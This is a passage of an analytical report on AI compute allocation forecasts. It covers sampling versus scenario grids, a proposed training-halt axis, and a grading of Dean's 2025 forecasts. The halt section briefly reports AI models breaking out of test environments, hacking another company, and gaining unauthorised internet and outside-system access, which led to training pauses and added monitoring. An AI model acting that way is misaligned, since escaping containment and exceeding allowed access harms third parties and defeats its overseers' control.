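Sampling is better than a grid for quantities that have a measured range and no strategic meaning, such as utilisation, which Epoch AI sampled when estimating the cost of final training runs. Unlike a grid, sampling can also be used to estimate probabilities, such as the chance of a run above 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. It also takes fewer calculations when there are many inputs. A grid for ten uncertain inputs with three values each would need 59,049 cells, while a few thousand random draws would give a good estimate of the distribution of results.

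But a simulation needs a distribution for every input and a rule for how the inputs vary together. The rule is easy to forget, because software will run without one, drawing each input independently. In the calculation above, switching from independence to perfect correlation widened the 80% interval from 13-fold to 120-fold. If a simulation draws each use's share separately, the shares will rarely add up to 100%, so the forecaster also has to draw a positive weight for each use and divide it by the sum of the weights.

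A grid works better for choices and turning points whose probability nobody can defensibly estimate, such as a price war or a decision to keep the best models for internal research. It also lets the reader change one assumption and see the effect, which a single interval does not. The best design for compute allocation is probably a few scenarios for company strategy and supply, with utilisation, run length and similar terms sampled within each. Kumar and Manning partly do this by sampling the largest-run share but not the training share.

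AI Economy Timelines lists a probabilistic combination of its models as future work. For now, it recommends that later stages use only three of the sixteen cells: the slowest, the base and the fastest. This loses the main advantage of a grid, because someone who sees only the slowest and fastest cells can't tell which assumptions account for the difference between them.

### A halt to training as a third axis

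All sixteen cells assume that companies keep training. AI Economy Timelines' *Project Scope* mentions a regulated slowdown only as an optional extra supply case. A slowdown belongs on the allocation axis, because when a company stops training, its chips go to another use or stand idle. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, and what they published about the pauses gives a first idea of how that axis could include them.

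In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service its training runs use to execute code, then restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks, and that the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, as Fortune (2026) also reported. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, while the company continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

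OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a partial account of where the compute went. On 7 August, OpenAI imposed further restrictions on Astra because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease. These figures imply that Astra-class models' share of the compute in these workloads fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%.

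This is good evidence that researchers quickly find other work for chips when a company restricts one model. But it covers only one week and one kind of workload, and researchers could still train other models under the restrictions. In the earlier shutdown, by contrast, compute for reinforcement learning dropped sharply after 20 July, and OpenAI does not say whether those chips did other research, served customers or stood idle. Most of the Astra-class experiments that did run before 7 August tested the new safeguards.

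OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days and also covered internal use of the frontier models, according to the company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Neither article reports how OpenAI used the chips during the pause. Unlike a halt to training alone, this pause also took the best models away from research automation.

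Anthropic's pauses were narrower. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month so that staff could repair faulty ones. After its own models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations, it paused training in the higher-risk environments for several weeks, and most of it had resumed by the end of August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) does not report how the company used the affected compute during the pauses, though it describes staff moves in some detail. These include about 150 product engineers who moved to security, reliability and privacy in an effort that began before the incidents.

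These pauses were too short to show up in a grid with one value per year. Two weeks is 4% of a year. Even if the hold on OpenAI's largest run began with the shutdown on 20 July, it lasted 39 days, or 11% of a year. A run that starts late can still use all of its planned compute, so a pause may delay the model without making it smaller.

A longer halt would free enough compute to matter, and its effect on allocation would depend on where the chips go. In the base cell for 2030, training takes 24% of usable compute and frontier developers account for 60% of that, so a complete halt to their training would free 14.4% of the world's usable compute. The table shows four simple possibilities for where that compute could go.

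| Where the freed compute goes | Effect on the shares in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Customers | Inference rises from 60% to 74.4% |
| Research experiments | Experiments rise from 10% to 24.4% |
| Other developers' training | Training stays at 24% |
| Nowhere | Reserved or idle compute rises from 1% to 15.4% |

Only the last possibility reduces the amount of AI work. If the compute goes to experiments, the halt could even speed up research on algorithms. If experiment compute has a weight of 0.85 in research output, as Dean's split implies, 2.4 times as much experiment compute would roughly double research output. Some of the discoveries would be of little use until large training runs resumed.

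A limit on run size would change the shares much less. Stopping only the largest run would free 1.3% of compute in the same cell. But a worldwide limit of 10²⁷ FLOP per run would give all sixteen cells the same largest run in 2030, because the largest run in every cell would otherwise exceed 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Differences in supply and allocation would then affect only how many runs reach the limit and how the remaining chips are used.

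New safeguards can also change the shares after training resumes. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, four times the ratio Dean assumes. Safety and evaluation get 1% of all compute in the grid's base case, but monitoring a tenth of the inference in 2040 at OpenAI's rate would take 1.3%.

The grid would need one more change to include a halt. It calculates each year's largest run from that year's supply and shares alone, so a company that stopped training throughout 2030 would return to its original path in 2031. But the company would have missed a year of experience with large runs, and it might have lost customers to developers who kept training. It might also resume with more chips and put a larger share of them into one run.

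Investors would also respond to a halt, so this axis affects supply. In the project's sensitivity test, halving the capital available in every year reduces usable compute in 2040 to about 55% of the base value. If a halt reduced capital by that much, the largest run in the base cell for 2040 would shrink from 6.9 × 10²⁸ to about 3.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, even if training had resumed many years earlier.

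## How the 2025 forecasts compare with 2025 and 2026

Dean's April 2025 forecast can now be compared with later estimates, most of which come from Epoch AI. The leading company is OpenAI, as in Dean's projections.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold, about 16 million running | Close |
| Leading company's share | 9% | 10–15% of running chips | Close |
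| Leading company's compute spending, 2025 | $12.5 billion or $16 billion | $16 billion reported | Close |
| Leading company's compute spending, 2026 | $30 billion or $40 billion | About $50 billion planned | Too low, if the plan holds |
| Power for the world's AI data centres, end of 2025 | 15 GW | About 30 GW | Too low |
| Share for external inference, 2025 | 30% | About 50% | Probably too low |
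| Largest run by May 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | Largest public estimate for any model: about 5 × 10²⁶ | Probably too high |
| Largest run by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | No public estimates for closed 2026 models | Unlikely, but not refuted |

### Chips and money

Dean counts chips once manufacturers have produced them, so the fair comparison is with chips sold. His forecast was 10% too low by that measure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts delivered chips and defines an H100e by peak 8-bit speed, whereas Dean multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. The two measures usually give about the same result.

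Dean started from a higher base and expected slower growth than Epoch AI estimates. He put the world stock at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's estimate that the stock tripled in 2025 implies fewer than 7 million. Part of the difference comes from older chips, because Dean includes about 2 million H100e from before 2023 and Epoch AI's data for several manufacturers begin later. If only new chips are counted, Dean forecast 11 million H100e for 2025, and Epoch AI's figures imply about 13 million.

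The leading company's share also depends on whether one counts only running chips or all chips sold. Epoch AI's 10–15% is a share of running chips. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e were 8.7% of all chips sold, close to Dean's 9%.

Dean's forecasts for other companies were less accurate. He expected xAI to add 1.3 million H100e in 2025, based on an announcement that it would spend about $30 billion on servers. That would have given it about 1.5 million, but Epoch AI estimates that it had 615,000. For Google, his figures imply about 4 million at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates roughly 5 million.

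For each year, Dean gives one figure for compute spending in his table of compute uses and another in his table of costs, and does not reconcile them. The reported $16 billion for 2025 matches the higher figure, but choosing that figure afterwards would make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

OpenAI seems to have paid more per H100e in 2025 than the $12,500 that Dean's lower figure implies. If its stock grew at a constant percentage rate from 386,000 H100e to 1.74 million during the year, it averaged about 900,000, close to Dean's 1 million. Spending of $16 billion then comes to about $17,800 per H100e.

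The same issue affects the 2026 forecast. For the lower figure, Dean assumes that $30 billion pays for an average of 4 million H100e. At OpenAI's 2025 price, $50 billion would pay for only 2.8 million. Newer chips offer more computing power per dollar, but Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% that year. OpenAI could therefore spend more than Dean forecast and still have less compute.

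Dean also underestimated power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about Europe's position in AI, puts global AI data-centre capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026, twice Dean's figure. He assumed 750 watts per H100e, whereas OpenAI's disclosed capacity works out at about 1,090 watts per H100e.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) scores each of the scenario's quantitative predictions by how fast real progress was relative to the predicted pace. Progress was 58–66% of the predicted pace when averaged by category. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. These averages are probably higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, and those did well. The group describes compute growth as mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. It was grading its own work, but it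 published the individual grades in a spreadsheet.

It also found that the leader was up to two months ahead, instead of the three to nine months it had predicted. This makes the "leading company" harder to identify. Dean writes that his projections could describe any of the top one to three companies, which makes them harder to prove wrong. For example, by the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, which matches his higher figure for 2026, while OpenAI's plan exceeds it.

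### More chips for customers, fewer for development

There is much less evidence on allocation. OpenAI's roughly even split between serving customers and development in 2025 suggests that Dean's 30% for external inference was too low. With an average of 900,000 H100e, an even split puts about 450,000 on each. Dean forecast 300,000 for serving customers and 680,000 for development. OpenAI would then have had about a third less development compute than he expected, even though its total was close to his forecast. The even split comes from spending figures, so the shares of chips could be somewhat different.

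No comparable figures exist for the uses within development, so Dean's 2025 shares for synthetic data, experiments and research automation could be right or badly wrong. The agreement on total compute isn't evidence for or against them.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's spending on development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. But the final training run for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably smaller than the one for GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this mainly to better post-training methods.

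Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pre-training, and much cheaper. Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training give equal performance. Tripling the post-training would then add $4 million, while tripling the pre-training would add $40 million.

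OpenAI could have applied these methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but scaling up post-training takes high-quality data, which take time to collect, and many test runs, which are slower and more expensive with a larger model. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models had been outperforming its own at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI therefore scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as its time, data and experiment compute allowed. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though it is unclear how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a larger model into a smaller one.

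This is an outsider's explanation, but it fits the spending figures. A company can double its development budget and still train a smaller model if it spends the extra money on finding out what to train. Dean expected the shift towards post-training, which gets half of training compute in his 2025 column, but he also expected the largest run to keep growing. He expected experiment compute to become a growing bottleneck in 2027, but if Epoch AI is right, it was already limiting OpenAI in 2025.

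Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million of post-training in the example would grow to $20 million after four months, matching pre-training, and to $200 million after eight. From then on, tripling post-training would nearly triple the cost of the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

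### The largest runs

Dean's forecast of 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2025 was probably too high. The largest public estimate for any model is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, which came out that July. Epoch AI puts its training cost at around $500 million. At $1.50–$3.00 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, that would pay for 2–4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the compute estimate is roughly plausible. At the same utilisation, Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's number of chips and training time give 1–5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

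Dean arrived at the forecast of 10²⁷ FLOP by assigning all of OpenAI's training compute to one model. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of that size would probably have used around half of them for three months. He called this "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed the chips to serve users and run experiments.

His forecast of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026 is harder to test. The AI Futures Project's best guess in early 2026 was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. If so, the forecast was too high by a factor of about eight or more. But the group stresses that this estimate is extremely uncertain, and a company could also have trained a larger model and never released it.

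A training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have been difficult to fit into one data centre. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest site could complete more than 20 such runs a month. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so 20 runs come to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the larger run would have taken up to ten months at that site. A company could have finished sooner by connecting several sites.

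The public evidence on GPT-6 Astra's training compute is a GPU count. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that the run used more than 100,000 GPUs, a first for OpenAI. The article also mentions 100,000 server racks, but at 72 GPUs each these would hold 7.2 million GPUs, far more than OpenAI has. If the run used the equivalent of 250,000 H100s at 30% utilisation, three months of training would take about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 8.6 months about 1.7 × 10²⁷. Either would probably exceed GPT-4.5's training compute, as Epoch AI predicted.

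Reaching 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the same chips would take about 20 months. Astra was therefore probably smaller than the model Dean expected to finish training seven months before Astra's release, although many more chips, higher utilisation or 8-bit arithmetic could have brought it to the same size. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. If these are similar chips, they would equal about 1 million H100s, roughly half the number Dean assigns to the run he expects to end in March 2027.

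Benchmark scores can't replace the missing evidence. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI looks for models that score at least as well as others known to have been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This works less well after training methods change. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, so scores alone would probably lead someone to conclude that GPT-5 used more training compute.

Dean anticipated some of this in his confidence labels. He called his forecasts of chip production and company shares "uncertain but informed" and his division of a company's compute a best guess. He also called his forecasts of training runs "uncertain but informed", although the size of those runs depends directly on that division.

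### Forecasts that share inputs

Several later forecasts look like support for Dean's numbers but partly repeat them. Kumar and Manning took their training share of 40% for 2025 and 2026 directly from him. They also gave his 3.4-fold growth rate three times the weight of the historical rate of 6.3 in Epoch AI's training data:

(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1

If Dean's 40% is wrong, their figure is wrong for the same reason. The alternative they cite, Epoch AI's *GATE* model, was developed separately and is the closest thing to a second estimate. It gives a training share of 90% in 2024 and 70% in 2028, roughly twice Dean's figure.

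Kumar and Manning forecast no model above 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2025, even at their 95th percentile, while Dean expected one by May. They set the largest run of 2024 at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimate for GPT-4o, and assumed that the largest run in each later year would use only part of that year's training compute. The public estimates for 2025 are consistent with their forecast. For the end of 2026, their median is two models above 10²⁷ FLOP, with a 90% interval from zero to five. Astra may be above that threshold.

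Their median of seven models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2025 is also close to Epoch AI's projection of ten by 2026, if "by 2026" means by the start of that year. This agreement is more informative because Epoch AI started from investment in the largest cluster rather than from Dean's compute shares. The two forecasts are still not fully independent, because both rely on Epoch AI's database for the past distribution of model sizes.

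Europe 2031 says its global projection draws heavily on the AI Futures Project's April 2025 forecast, which put world AI capacity at 435 GW by 2030. Europe 2031 lowers this to about 370 GW by 2031, in line with unpublished work by the same group. It also takes China's future share of 15% from that work.

It checks the total against a separate estimate that the world will have about 700 of the lithography machines needed for advanced chips by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI, they could produce chips for 390–430 GW between 2026 and 2031. This shows that 370 GW is physically possible, but it would show the same for a forecast of 200 GW. Europe 2031's estimate for Europe is more independent, because it adds up existing and announced data centres.

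The forecast and the later estimates could also share some errors, because Dean and Epoch AI draw on each other's work. Dean took his 1.35-fold annual improvement in chip efficiency from Epoch AI, and Epoch AI thanked him for feedback on its May 2026 article about company compute. The risk of shared errors is smallest for OpenAI's total compute, because the company's disclosure of its power capacity and press reports of its spending lead to similar numbers of chips.
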